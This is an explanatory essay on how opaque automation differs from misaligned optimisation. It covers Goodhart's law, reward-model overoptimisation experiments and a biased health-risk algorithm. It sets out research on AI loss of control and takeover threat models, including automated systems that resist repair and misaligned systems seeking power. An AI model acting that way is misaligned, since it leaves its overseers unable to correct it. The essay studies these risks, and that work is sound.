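# Warning signs that opaque automation is turning into misaligned optimisation

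## What is the difference between opaque automation and misaligned optimisation?

Opaque automation is automated decision-making that the people responsible for it cannot explain well enough to predict or check. Misaligned optimisation occurs when a system keeps pursuing a measurable stand-in for a goal after further increases in that measure have stopped serving the goal. The difference is between how well people understand a system and where the system is heading. People can easily confuse the two because some of the systems that worry people most, such as the software that picks posts for a social media feed, may have both properties.

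Companies already leave part of product recommendation, trading and logistics to algorithms, and American police departments use software to predict crime. AI safety researchers, who study how to prevent AI systems from doing harm, ask whether enough automation of this kind could lead a whole society towards goals that nobody chose.

Most of these systems optimise a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the goal people care about. Reported crime is a proxy for crime, and clicks are a proxy for interest. The proxy gap is the difference between how well a system does on its proxy and how well it serves the goal. Some gap nearly always exists, and a proxy can be useful despite it. Misaligned optimisation is a stricter condition, which begins when raising the proxy score further does nothing for the goal or harms it, and the system keeps raising the score anyway.

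CompStat, a system US police departments use to track crime and police activity, shows why the stricter condition matters. Its figures affect officers' pay and promotion. Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying “What failure looks like”*, reports that in one year New York's recorded crime was down 80%, while officers in interviews put the real fall at about 40%. Crime still fell by the officers' estimate, so the gap doesn't show that chasing the statistic had stopped helping. The stronger evidence is that officers under-recorded crimes and targeted people of the same race and age as known offenders to improve their figures. Clarke considers it only plausible that this pressure left cities less safe than they would have been without CompStat.

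### Why neither condition implies the other

CompStat was a set of statistics that anyone in the department could read. The diet that the mathematician George Dantzig computed for himself is an even plainer case. In the late 1940s Dantzig invented the simplex algorithm, an efficient method for solving linear optimisation problems. *Critiquing “What failure looks like”* retells how he later applied it to his own meals. He gathered accurate data, set the coefficients with care and told his wife to feed him whatever the IBM 701 computer prescribed. The first answer included 500 gallons of vinegar. He removed vinegar from the list of foods, and the next answer included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more rounds he gave up and ate a common-sense diet. Dantzig understood every part of the calculation, but it was still badly aimed. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which raised debts against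 welfare recipients by averaging their annual income, was about as simple and did far more damage.

A system can also be opaque without being misaligned. Suppose a neural network flags tumours on scans and biopsies keep confirming its results, but its makers cannot say which features it relies on. Recommendation algorithms may be both opaque and misaligned. Clarke cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell's claim that algorithms that maximise clicks push users towards more extreme views, because people with extreme views click more predictably. Clarke offers no measurement of this mechanism.

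| | More of the proxy still serves the goal | More of the proxy no longer serves the goal |
|---|---|---|
| The people responsible can explain the system | A payroll program that applies published tax rates | Dantzig's diet; Robodebt |
| The people responsible cannot explain it | A tumour detector whose results biopsies confirm | A click-maximising feed, if Russell is right |

So whether people can fully explain a system does not settle whether it is misaligned. But opacity makes misalignment harder to detect. Dantzig could see from the printout that something was wrong with his objective, whereas people who run an opaque system often have to wait for its effects and work backwards from them.

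### What steering requires

Steering is misaligned optimisation that shapes what people and institutions do and that they can no longer readily correct. It has three requirements:

1. A system is pursuing a proxy.
2. The proxy has come apart from the goal, so that more of it no longer helps.
3. People can no longer readily correct the system, whether by changing the proxy, overruling the outputs or switching it off.

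Dantzig's diet met the first two and failed the third, since his wife could cook something else. The third can also hold alone. Clarke imagines research showing that using electricity will make the long-run future worse, and expects people would look for modifications and attack the study, but not give up electricity. Society depends too heavily on the grid to abandon it, yet nobody would say the grid is steering anyone.

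Opacity is not one of the three. It mainly affects the third, because people have trouble correcting what they cannot predict. It can also hide the second.

### From "get what you measure" to failed repairs

The idea that ordinary proxies could end in this condition spread largely through *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019), a post on the forum LessWrong by Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. Part one of the post, "You get what you measure", describes a slower failure in place of the familiar image of a malicious machine that surprises its makers.

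Christiano starts by contrasting two tasks. Someone who wants to persuade Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob figure out whether voting for Alice would bring about the society he wants is different, because no quick measurement can settle whether the help succeeded. Christiano lists similar pairs: fewer reported crimes versus fewer crimes, higher reported life satisfaction versus a good life, and wealth on paper versus real control over resources.

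Measurable goals are already easier to pursue than goals that are hard to measure. Machine learning widens this difference because it can search an enormous number of strategies and keep whatever scores well, and it does so inside institutions that already favour what they can count. People then try to use this ability by building proxies for what they care about, but over time the proxies stop reflecting it. For example, profit is a proxy for value to consumers, but it stops being a good one when the best way to raise it is to manipulate consumers and capture regulators. Similarly, law enforcement reduces complaints, but eventually does so by suppressing them and hiding its own failures.

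In this argument, people at first notice the problem, improve the proxy and add restrictions against the worst abuses. As the systems grow more complex, the repair work becomes too hard for human reasoning, so people hand that to trial and error as well. The repair process then also pursues something easy to measure. Eventually, large-scale repairs fail because millions of systems, each pursuing a simple goal, collectively work against them.

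Christiano doubts there would be a single moment when people agreed that things had gone wrong. Incomes would really rise for a time. States that slowed automation would fall behind economically and militarily. Educated people would disagree in good faith about whether the purposes the systems served were worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials.

He did not present this as the likely future. In the discussion beneath the post, he wrote that in his median outcome people solve alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe, and that the period part one describes could look brief to an onlooker. He later added that he expects the problem to become permanent mainly through power-seeking by misaligned systems. Part one therefore supports the first two requirements fairly fully but leaves much of the third to a separate argument about AI systems that act to gain and hold influence. In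 a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he said nobody could roll the changes back because almost all the "people" active in the world, most of them by then machines, would not want to. His talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* brings opacity directly into the story by describing a world in which very few humans understand the most important domains.

Clarke tries to supply the missing detail by describing five mechanisms that could block correction. Competing firms and governments fall behind their rivals if they alone give up a profitable proxy. Those who profit lobby against regulation. The evidence is ambiguous because the numbers everyone can cite are the ones the systems are raising. People come to depend on the systems and lose the skills to replace them. Finally, the systems work against repair because it would lower their scores. Clarke expects the first three mechanisms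 to cause delay and the last two to make the condition permanent. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who commented on Clarke's essay, likewise put most weight on dependence and the systems' opposition to repair.

Shah found one of Clarke's historical precedents, the colonisation of New Zealand, surprisingly apt. Each Māori tribe gained by trading land for guns and tools, and tribes without guns suffered terribly in the Musket Wars. Relations were mostly peaceful at first, and the trade was enriching. By the time British and Māori interests had clearly diverged, the settlers could hold their position through broken agreements, confiscation and war. Clarke calls such precedents far from decisive. They show that a series of individually sensible bargains can end in a loss of control that no party agreed to, but the settlers had plans of their own, which a pricing algorithm does not have.

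### Drift without a disobedient machine

In Christiano's story, designers give systems the wrong objective. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that a society could stop serving human interests even if every AI system did exactly what its designers intended.

They start from the claim that economies, states and cultures now serve human interests fairly well, for two reasons. People control them explicitly by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. People also have implicit influence, which is easier to miss, because these institutions need them to function. In the United States, labour has received about 60% of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. A firm that needs workers and customers has to offer them something. If AI systems replace people in most work, that need weakens. The explicit controls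 weaken too, because strikes lose their force and consumers have less to spend. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has little incentive to represent its citizens.

Two further claims explain how people could lose influence over what institutions pursue, as well as bargaining power. The first is that where institutions already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI systems will follow those rewards more effectively than people did. The second is that institutions affect one another, so companies can use economic power to shape policy and opinion, and the resulting policy brings them more economic power. Managers who insist on close human oversight also lose to competitors who do not.

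Here the proxy belongs to the institution. Profit and growth went together with human welfare partly because producing them required people. Once it doesn't, a program that faithfully maximises profit is pursuing a proxy that no longer reliably tracks human welfare. In the milder version, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, output rises sharply and people may live comfortably on capital income or state payments, but their influence over what the economy produces shrinks towards zero. Gross domestic product would not reveal this loss of influence.

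All of this is inferred from incentives. The stable labour share supports the premise that institutions have needed people so far, but it doesn't show how quickly that could change. The argument also depends on AI becoming a better substitute for human thought across nearly all work. If people remain indispensable for some of that work, they also keep some of their implicit influence. Kulveit and colleagues do propose ways to estimate how much influence people retain.

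### Passive loss of control

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, distinguishes "active" loss of control, in which AI systems behave in ways that undermine human control, from "passive" loss of control, which is close to opaque automation. In the passive kind, people delegate important decisions to systems that are too opaque, complex or fast for meaningful oversight, or they trust the systems so much that they stop checking. Competition encourages both. The report ties the concern partly to research on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation too readily.

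There has been little research on passive loss of control, as the 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* says. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) sets the idea aside in a footnote and covers related matters in a chapter on human autonomy. Researchers still use the category, for example in the October paper *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026).

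Passive loss of control is a wider condition than steering. It consists of opaque automation (or sheer trust) together with the third requirement, whether or not the systems pursue a bad proxy. A country that handed its tax assessments to a system nobody could check would have lost control passively even if every assessment were fair. The condition is still worth watching for, because the country couldn't tell if the assessments stopped being fair.

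### Three objections

*Critiquing "What failure looks like"* uses Dantzig's diet in the first of its three objections, which is that people have aimed new methods of optimisation badly before, noticed, and stopped. This is a fair point, and Dantzig and his contemporaries did use the new methods to great effect on other problems, which played a major part in developing the field of operations research. But Dantzig never found a proxy that worked for his diet. Each restriction he added produced a new absurdity, much as Christiano would predict, and he escaped because he could ignore the computer without losing anything. The absurdity was obvious before anyone ate anything, the consequences fell on one person, and no rival was gaining on him by following the computer's advice. None of Clarke's five mechanisms was present. History therefore gives good grounds to expect correction where errors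 are visible and stopping is easy, and much weaker grounds elsewhere.

Bureaucracies and firms pursued proxies long before computers. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, the economist Robin Hanson argued that Christiano's fears do not fit the large economic literature on agency failures, the losses people suffer when they pay someone else to act for them. He asked readers to picture a rich twelve-year-old, perhaps a king or queen, who must hire agents to manage a fortune or a kingdom. *And the AI would have got away with it too, if...* quotes him as saying it is "far from obvious" that the child does worse with more capable agents, and Hanson suspected the opposite.

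Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, reviewed that literature and concluded that it does not transfer easily to AI risk. Its models rarely include an agent more intelligent than the person it works for, their results are sensitive to small changes in assumptions, and they measure harm too narrowly, by agency rents (what an agent extracts beyond the ordinary price of its work). Carlier and Davidson still thought extended models could help, since rents might let AI agents accumulate wealth and influence. This weakens Hanson's objection but does not establish Christiano's claim. Hanson's example also assumes a child who can choose among agents, and the third requirement concerns whether people keep that choice.

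Shah also argued that institutions need not become harder to understand if AI systems replace people one for one, because researchers can inspect a machine-learning system far more closely than a human brain. Another commenter answered that it is easier to learn why a newspaper editor put an article on the front page than why Facebook's algorithm showed someone a post, because one can question the editor. Clarke added that competition might favour institutions structured quite differently from human ones. Shah conceded this and said his argument that institutions would stay interpretable was not particularly strong.

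The remaining objection is that the change may be gradual, with no distinct transition to detect. Christiano partly concedes this. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues go further in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026). They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and argue that it comes in degrees, differs from one level to another, and depends on whose control is in question. By their definition, people have been losing control of one thing or another for a very long time. Others expect a threshold. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) describes "accumulative" loss of control, in which weaknesses build up until a trigger point. In the discussion of Christiano's post, one participant thought the middle ground was unstable because people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to reverse most of the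 damage, while people who had lost the power to reverse it would go on to lose nearly everything.

Nobody has evidence that settles this. "Readily" in the third requirement is a matter of degree, so it has to be judged by how long a correction takes, what it costs, and whether anyone still has the authority and skill to make it. These can worsen steadily without any sudden change. The decline can still be measured, but somebody has to choose the point at which to raise the alarm because there is no obvious one.

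### What automation changes

If proxies are old, the case for special concern rests on what automated systems do differently. The most obvious difference is speed. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI labour to run too fast, and on too large and complex a scale, for people to oversee closely. Speed also raises optimisation pressure, meaning how hard designers push a system to raise its proxy. A process that can try a million variations will find ways to raise the proxy that a committee would never have found. Clarke points out that speed could also help, since people might have acted sooner on climate change if its effects had come faster. He tentatively guesses that faster change is worse on balance, because institutions respond slowly even when the people in them are alarmed.

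Scale matters because software is cheap to copy. Human experts take years to train and differ from one another, whereas a firm can run the same model everywhere for the cost of the computing power. The model's errors then repeat everywhere, and no neighbouring office does the job differently, so there is nothing to compare the model with.

The loss of human discretion may be the most important of these changes, and it is the hardest to see. A clerk who meets an absurd result can query it, delay it or quietly refuse. Clarke lists common sense, alongside constitutional checks and balances, among the correctives that human institutions contain and automated ones may lack. Kulveit and colleagues similarly observe that even states that committed atrocities depended on human participation, which left people some influence over them. Automation removes that participation as a side effect of saving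 labour, usually without anyone deciding that the check was unnecessary.

### Four candidate signs

The first requirement is usually easy to check, because designers generally know what quantity they train or reward a system to increase. Evidence on the second and third is harder to find, but four signs could provide some.

A widening proxy gap is relevant to the second requirement. Detecting it requires an independent measure of the goal, one that nobody trains or rewards the system to raise. The gap can widen while the goal still advances, so whether the independent measure is rising or falling matters as much as the size of the gap.

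The override rate is the share of automated outputs that human reviewers reject or change. It falls when reviewers stop checking, but also when the system improves. To tell which has happened, you need the catch rate, which is the share of wrong outputs that reviewers reject or change.

Audits that fail, or that nobody can carry out, are relevant to the second and third together. An outsider who cannot examine a system cannot establish that its proxy has diverged from the goal or say what to fix. A failed or impossible audit is direct evidence that the system is opaque, but only indirect evidence that its aim is bad.

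The last sign is the unexplained interaction, an event that several automated systems produce together and whose cause investigators cannot establish within a stated time. It bears on the third requirement, at a level where no single operator can make the correction. It is the weakest evidence of the four about the systems' goals, because systems that each pursue a sensible proxy can still interfere with one another.

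Steering needs all three requirements at once, so none of these signs can establish it alone. For example, a widening gap is a management problem if people can close it next week, and a falling override rate may be a success if the system serves its goal. A sign's usefulness as a warning also depends on its lead time, the interval between when it is first recorded and when correction becomes much harder or the harm is done.

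## How can the gap between a proxy and its goal be measured?

To measure the gap, you need to measure both the proxy and the goal. The proxy is easy to measure because the system produces its score as it works. The goal is much harder to measure, so the most exact measurements of the gap come from laboratory experiments in which researchers built an artificial goal and scored outputs against it. In most of these experiments, optimising an imperfect proxy improved the goal score at first and then lowered it, while the proxy score kept rising.

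Economists call this pattern Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who described it in 1975 while writing about monetary policy. The usual wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) retells a case from Hanoi in 1902. The French colonial government feared plague and wanted fewer rats, so it paid a bounty for dead rats and later for tails alone. Residents delivered thousands of tails. Then people began to see live rats without tails, which catchers had perhaps released to breed, and some residents set up rat farms. When the government ended the bounty, the now worthless rats went free and the rat population surged. An official who looked only at the tail count would have seen success until the bounty ended.

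### Why a proxy helps before it harms

The rat farmers exploited the bounty on purpose, but a proxy can fail without any cheating. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) presents a mathematical model in which the proxy's only fault is that it leaves things out. A person values several attributes of the world and wants more of each. Resources are limited, so past some point more of one attribute means less of another. The person gives a machine a proxy that includes only some of the attributes, and the machine increases the proxy however it can.

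Their example is a recommendation system whose designer values ad revenue, engagement quality (meaningful interactions), content diversity and community well-being. True value is the sum of the four. Users have limited attention, which the model represents by capping the sum of the four attributes' squares at 100. Well-being is extremely hard to measure, and the designer includes only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy.

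Suppose those two start at 1 each, diversity and well-being start at 7 each, and no attribute can fall below zero. If the system raises the two measured attributes together and takes the attention equally from the other two, the figures run like this:

| Revenue and engagement quality, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 2 | 6.8 | 4 | 17.6 |
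| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Raising both measured attributes from 1 to 2 uses 6 units of the attention budget, which the system can free by lowering diversity and well-being by about 0.2 each. Raising them from 6 to 7 uses 26 units and requires lowering diversity and well-being by 2.7 each. Both steps raise the proxy score by 2, so a designer who watches only the proxy can't see that the first raises true value by 1.6 while the second lowers it by 3.5.

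Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that whenever a machine's optimisation of a proxy settles, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its lowest possible level. Otherwise, the machine could still trade some of that attribute for more of a measured one. They also prove a stronger result, which assumes that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. For any level of true value, however bad, optimisation is guaranteed to end below it if at least one omitted attribute has a low enough minimum. This holds whichever attributes the designer picks and whatever algorithm the machine uses.

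In the forthcoming philosophy paper *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth objects that the stronger result depends heavily on the floor. He imagines a machine that maximises happiness in a world where both happiness and beauty are good. If both start at 3, for a total of 6, the machine ends with a total of about 4.25, a loss. If both start at 2, for a total of 4, it also ends at about 4.25, a small gain, because beauty can't fall below the floor. Neth adds that the first condition excludes any scale of value with a worst possible outcome, though proxies can plainly fail on such scales too.

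He proposes a weaker condition, which he calls Actual Balance. It holds when the world today has more than the minimum of some feature that the proxy omits, and every achievable world with the minimum of that feature is worse than today's. For example, a university department that rewards publication counts meets the condition if no number of extra papers could make up for its papers losing all significance. Under Actual Balance, maximising the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than doing nothing. The condition avoids the earlier problem with floors and requires little more than that something unmeasured matters a good deal.

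People who end up ahead may have been even better off earlier. In Neth's second case, the machine could pass through a point with 3.3 of each, a total of about 6.6, before the total falls to 4.25. Misaligned optimisation begins at that peak, well before the whole gain is lost. The proofs concern only the long run, so they don't establish when the peak comes.

### Measuring the turn

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) of OpenAI ran the founding experiment on measuring the gap between a proxy and its goal, reported in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Chatbot developers often train a reward model, a neural network that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer, and then train the chatbot to earn high scores from it. The reward model's score is a proxy for what people want.

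Collecting enough human judgements to trace the gap would have been too expensive, so Gao and colleagues replaced people with a large "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). They used it to compare 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the results. They then optimised a language model's answers for the proxy score and recorded how the gold score changed.

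They applied the pressure in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the answer with the highest proxy score is kept. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself to make high-scoring answers more likely.

Gao and colleagues measured optimisation pressure by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which shows how far a system's answers have shifted from those it gave before optimisation. To calculate it, you find how many times likelier each of the optimised system's answers has become, and average the logarithms of those ratios. If nothing has changed, the divergence is zero. Picking the best of 1,000 answers gives a divergence of about 5.9, and picking the best of 60,000 gives about 10. The formulas use d, the square root of the divergence, as the distance from the starting point.

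| Method | Gain in gold score | Where the gain peaks | Where the gain is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n sampling | d(a − b·d) | d = a/(2b) | d = a/b |
| Reinforcement learning | d(a − b·ln d) | d = exp(a/b − 1) | d = exp(a/b) |

Here, a is the benefit of optimisation pressure and b is how fast that benefit declines. Both depend on the optimisation method, the size of the proxy model and the amount of data used to train it.

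For reinforcement learning, the gain changes with distance d at a rate of a − b·ln d − b. The gain peaks where that rate is zero, at ln d = a/b − 1, and falls to zero at ln d = a/b, which is e (about 2.72) times the peak distance. Because divergence is the square of distance, the divergence at that point is about 7.4 times its value at the peak. With best-of-n sampling, the gain falls to zero sooner relative to its peak, at twice the distance and four times the divergence.

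Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, and it still held when they ran the experiment up to n = 60,000. The proxy score rose throughout, roughly in proportion to d, although they found no simple formula that fitted it well.

These curves are also fairly flat near the top. At twice the divergence at which the gain peaks, the formulas still give 92% of the peak gain under reinforcement learning and 83% under best-of-n sampling. Someone with a perfect measure of the goal could therefore miss the early decline unless they averaged over many cases.

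A single example can give a very misleading picture of the gap between a proxy and its goal. Gao and colleagues give the example of a riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Of 10 answers, the one with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", which scored 0.23 on the proxy and 0.48 on the gold model. The best of 100 by proxy score was a muddled answer about a tornado, which scored 0.90 on the proxy and −0.34 on the gold model. But the best of 30,000 was about a pothole, and it scored 0.55 on the gold model, higher than the sponge.

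The pothole answer also shows that the gold model is only a stand-in for human judgement, since a person would surely prefer the sponge. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want, so the experiment measures the gap between two models. That is enough to show how overoptimisation behaves when the goal is known exactly, which is why they used a gold model.

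### When a widening gap is harmless

Random error alone can widen the gap between a proxy and its goal. Suppose the proxy equals the goal plus random error, and the goal and the error follow bell curves with the same spread. Selecting for a high proxy score then selects equally for real quality and lucky errors, so each extra point on the proxy brings, on average, half a point of the goal. If a school admits pupils by a noisy test, they will be weaker on average than their marks suggest. This shortfall grows as the school raises the pass mark, but a higher pass mark still brings in better pupils.

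Random error of this kind can't make the gold score fall. Gao and colleagues expect that most of the fall comes from optimisation pushing the system to produce outputs of a kind nobody checked the proxy on. For example, longer answers may always be better in the training data, so the reward model learns to favour length. Optimisation then produces answers far longer than any in the data, and the extra length no longer helps.

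The figure to watch is how much the goal improves for each extra point on the proxy. Misaligned optimisation begins when that improvement falls to zero. Calculating this figure requires data on the goal as well as the proxy.

Other records from training may not be a good substitute for a missing measurement of the goal. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, studied methods that train a language model directly on preference data, without a separate reward model. They applied three such methods to models of three sizes, with seven settings for how far each model could drift from its starting point, and had GPT-4 compare the resulting summaries of Reddit posts with reference summaries. Quality rose and then fell as the models drifted further. With the loosest settings, models often did best after seeing only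 a quarter of the data. Among models of the same size, neither the training loss nor how accurately a model ranked preferred answers was clearly related to quality.

Rafailov and colleagues also found that their largest model showed little or no decline under one of the three methods. The reinforcement learning formula fitted their results well, but a simple quadratic in d fitted them about as well. The rise and fall therefore looks solid across methods, but the exact curve is less certain, including the figure of 7.4, which comes from one fitted formula.

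KL divergence is not a universal measure of optimisation pressure. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning produces far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for the same improvement or damage. A system can change a great deal without affecting either the proxy score or the gold score, and a small, targeted change can matter a lot. When they plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike.

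### How much more human judgement buys

The natural response to a failing proxy is to build a better one. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, larger reward models and more data both raised gold scores, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance.

Developers can also repair the proxy as they go. Gao and colleagues derived a formula which implies that the peak moves k times further out if a developer divides the optimisation into k equal stages and collects new judgements at each one. The formula assumes that a and b stay the same at every stage and that the distances add up, and they expect it to break down when the stages become very short. Within those limits, it supports the hopeful part of Christiano's story, in which people notice that a proxy is failing and fix it, provided their judgements are as reliable at the last stage as at the first.

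Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, ask how much any amount of judgement can buy. In their model, the average gain over the starting system is at most

σ√(2·min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the standard deviation of true quality among possible answers, K is the optimisation pressure measured as KL divergence, M is the number of human comparisons and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given question.

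The data limit comes from the number of relevant answers that the comparisons cover. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and only a share p of those bear on the question at hand, so the data can at most identify the best of about 2pM answers. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of N random draws lies on average no more than √(2·ln N) standard deviations above the mean, which grows very slowly with N. The K in the formula sets a separate limit, because a system that has moved only a little from its starting behaviour can gain only a little, however good its information.

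In the most generous case, where p = 1 and there is enough pressure for the data to be the limit, the ceiling is about 5.2σ with 300,000 comparisons and about 5.6σ with 3 million. Ten times the labelling work therefore raises the ceiling by about 8%. Aouad and colleagues recommend that K grow only in step with ln(pM), so ten times the data justifies about 2.3 more units of divergence. A developer who pushes harder risks optimising the proxy's errors. The formula gives the best result any method could achieve, so a real system pushed too far can fall well below it.

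The researchers tested the predicted growth with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then used them to select among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new questions. The best gold score rose with the square root of ln M, as predicted. The fit explained 97% to 99% of the variation with clean labels, and about 95% to 96% when random noise had changed a third of the labels.

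The test supports slow growth more firmly than it supports the exact formula. Plain ln M fitted almost as well, and slightly better for the smallest proxies with noisy labels. Selecting the best of 8,192 answers amounts to a K of only about 8, which at p = 1 would cap the gain at 4σ however much data there was. The experiment therefore provides little evidence on whether the ceiling is 5.2σ, and 3 million comparisons is ten times more than Aouad and colleagues tried. They also used no human judges and did not train a language model against the proxies. But both the theory and the data suggest that people can't easily make up for a bad proxy by collecting more data if the optimisation pressure on it grows quickly.

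### What carries over to society

Schools, police forces and markets use proxies for reasons similar to those that apply to language models. John and colleagues give three: officials can't observe most goals directly, can't predict every consequence of a rule, and need some way to rank their options. On John and colleagues' account, pressure towards failure arises when rewards depend on the proxy and there are many ways to raise it without serving the goal. Both conditions are common in public life, and more capable automation should make it easier to raise a proxy without serving its goal.

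Three laboratory results seem likely to hold elsewhere. Optimising a proxy that omits something valuable can drain resources from the thing omitted. A rising proxy score is no evidence that performance on the real goal hasn't started to fall. Better information may raise the safe amount of optimisation pressure only slowly.

The experiments' numbers do not carry over to a police force, because nobody can calculate its KL divergence to work out how far it has over-optimised a proxy. The experiments also left out some of the ways people respond to a proxy, such as manipulating it deliberately, as Hanoi's rat farmers did. Gao and colleagues judged their models too weak to manipulate the reward model deliberately, and warned that the curves may not hold for systems that can. Some systems may also change suddenly instead of following a smooth curve.

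Society also has defences that a language model in an experiment lacks. A firm that rewards its staff for the wrong thing, for example, may lose customers to a rival and have to change course. John and colleagues stress that pressure on a proxy doesn't guarantee failure, because such constraints may prevent it. They expect the worst failures where whoever sets the target faces few constraints, as in some public institutions. This is a serious argument against treating every imperfect target as the start of a decline, but it is weaker where rivals all use the same proxy, since none of them then gains by dropping it.

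### Finding an independent measure

The biggest difference is that society has no gold score, so someone has to find an independent measure of the goal and keep it out of the optimisation.

The measure used to check a proxy can be much cruder than the proxy itself. John and colleagues point out that Hanoi could not have run a continuous rat census or used one to pay individual catchers. Those are good reasons not to base a bounty on a census, but officials could have checked the bounty with much less data, by setting traps in a random sample of streets twice a year. The results would have been too slow and coarse to reward anyone, but good enough to show whether the number of rats was falling.

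Neth describes a strategy in which people optimise the best proxy they have, stop when true value starts to fall, and look for a better proxy before they continue. They need to know only whether true value is rising or falling, not by how much. They also don't have to measure the gap itself, which is difficult because the proxy and the goal rarely come in the same units. For example, people can't subtract a well-being score from a number of clicks, but they can see when clicks rise while well-being falls.

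Neth concedes that even the direction can be hard to establish. The harm may arrive long after the optimisation that caused it. A goal may also decline for unrelated reasons, such as a natural disaster, or hold steady because something else is hiding the damage. Leaving some places or users outside the scheme would help identify unrelated causes, which should affect them too, but this becomes difficult once a system covers everyone.

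A measure that is left out of training and pay can still lose its independence if it is used to choose between systems. Suppose a company tests 20 versions of its feed and launches whichever does best in a survey of users' well-being. By the best-of-n formula, this selection produces a divergence of about 2. One such choice probably does little harm, but a company that repeats it every month is optimising for the survey and will need another measure to find out whether its users are better off.

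The readings also have to begin before the system starts running. Without that baseline, a low score could mean either that the system made outcomes worse or that they were already that bad, and nobody can collect the baseline later.

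## Where has such a gap been found in systems in use?

Researchers have measured a proxy gap in an algorithm widely used by American health systems to choose patients for extra care, and in the software that ranks posts on Twitter, now called X. OpenAI has described one in a version of ChatGPT that it withdrew within days, but it published no figures. The public evidence on Facebook's 2018 change to its news feed is thinner.

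| System | Proxy | Goal | Independent measure | Who held it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health-risk algorithm | Next year's cost of care | Medical need | Diagnoses and test results | A hospital and the researchers it worked with |
| Facebook's feed from 2018 | Predicted interactions | Meaningful connection | Studies of posts that stressed or harmed users | Facebook |
| Twitter's (X's) feed | Predicted engagement, such as likes and replies | Posts that users value | Survey answers | Outside researchers |
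| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Reward signals that included users' ratings | Honest and useful answers | Expert testers' impressions | OpenAI |

### A health algorithm that predicted cost

American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are scarce, so they use software to find the patients who need them most. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used products at a large academic hospital. The software used a year of insurance claims to predict how much each patient's care would cost the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients in the top 3% of scores for the programme, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile.

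Cost is a reasonable proxy for need, since sicker patients usually receive more care. The algorithm also predicted cost well. Black and White patients with the same score went on to cost about the same ($5,147 and $4,995 respectively at the median score), so a check of the predictions against actual costs would have found little wrong. The Society of Actuaries, a professional body, had run a similar check on ten widely used algorithms, including this one, evaluating them by how accurately they predicted cost.

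Obermeyer and colleagues compared the scores with health records. At the score that triggered automatic entry, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same scores. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, care for Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less a year, so a score that accurately predicted cost understated how ill they were.

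The researchers simulated fairer admissions by replacing healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. The Black share of those automatically selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

This was a large proxy gap, but it probably wasn't misaligned optimisation across the whole patient population. Obermeyer and colleagues trained new models on the hospital's data that differed only in what they predicted, and looked at the 3% of patients each one ranked highest:

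| What the model predicted | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Even the cost model selected patients with 3.5 times as many chronic conditions as a random selection would have had. Cost therefore still served the goal on average, but much less well for one group than for another. A hospital that tracked only the average health of the patients it selected could easily have missed this difference.

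Doctors could have corrected the scores, because they saw patients' records before deciding whom to enrol. Of the patients who joined, 19.2% were Black. Picking at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, a difference small enough to be chance. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health at each score level would have given 26.9%.

Nothing in the paper suggests that the manufacturer had noticed the problem. The researchers contacted the company after finishing their analysis, and the company repeated it on its own data from 3.7 million patients. The company found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The two teams then tested a version that predicted a mixture of health and cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

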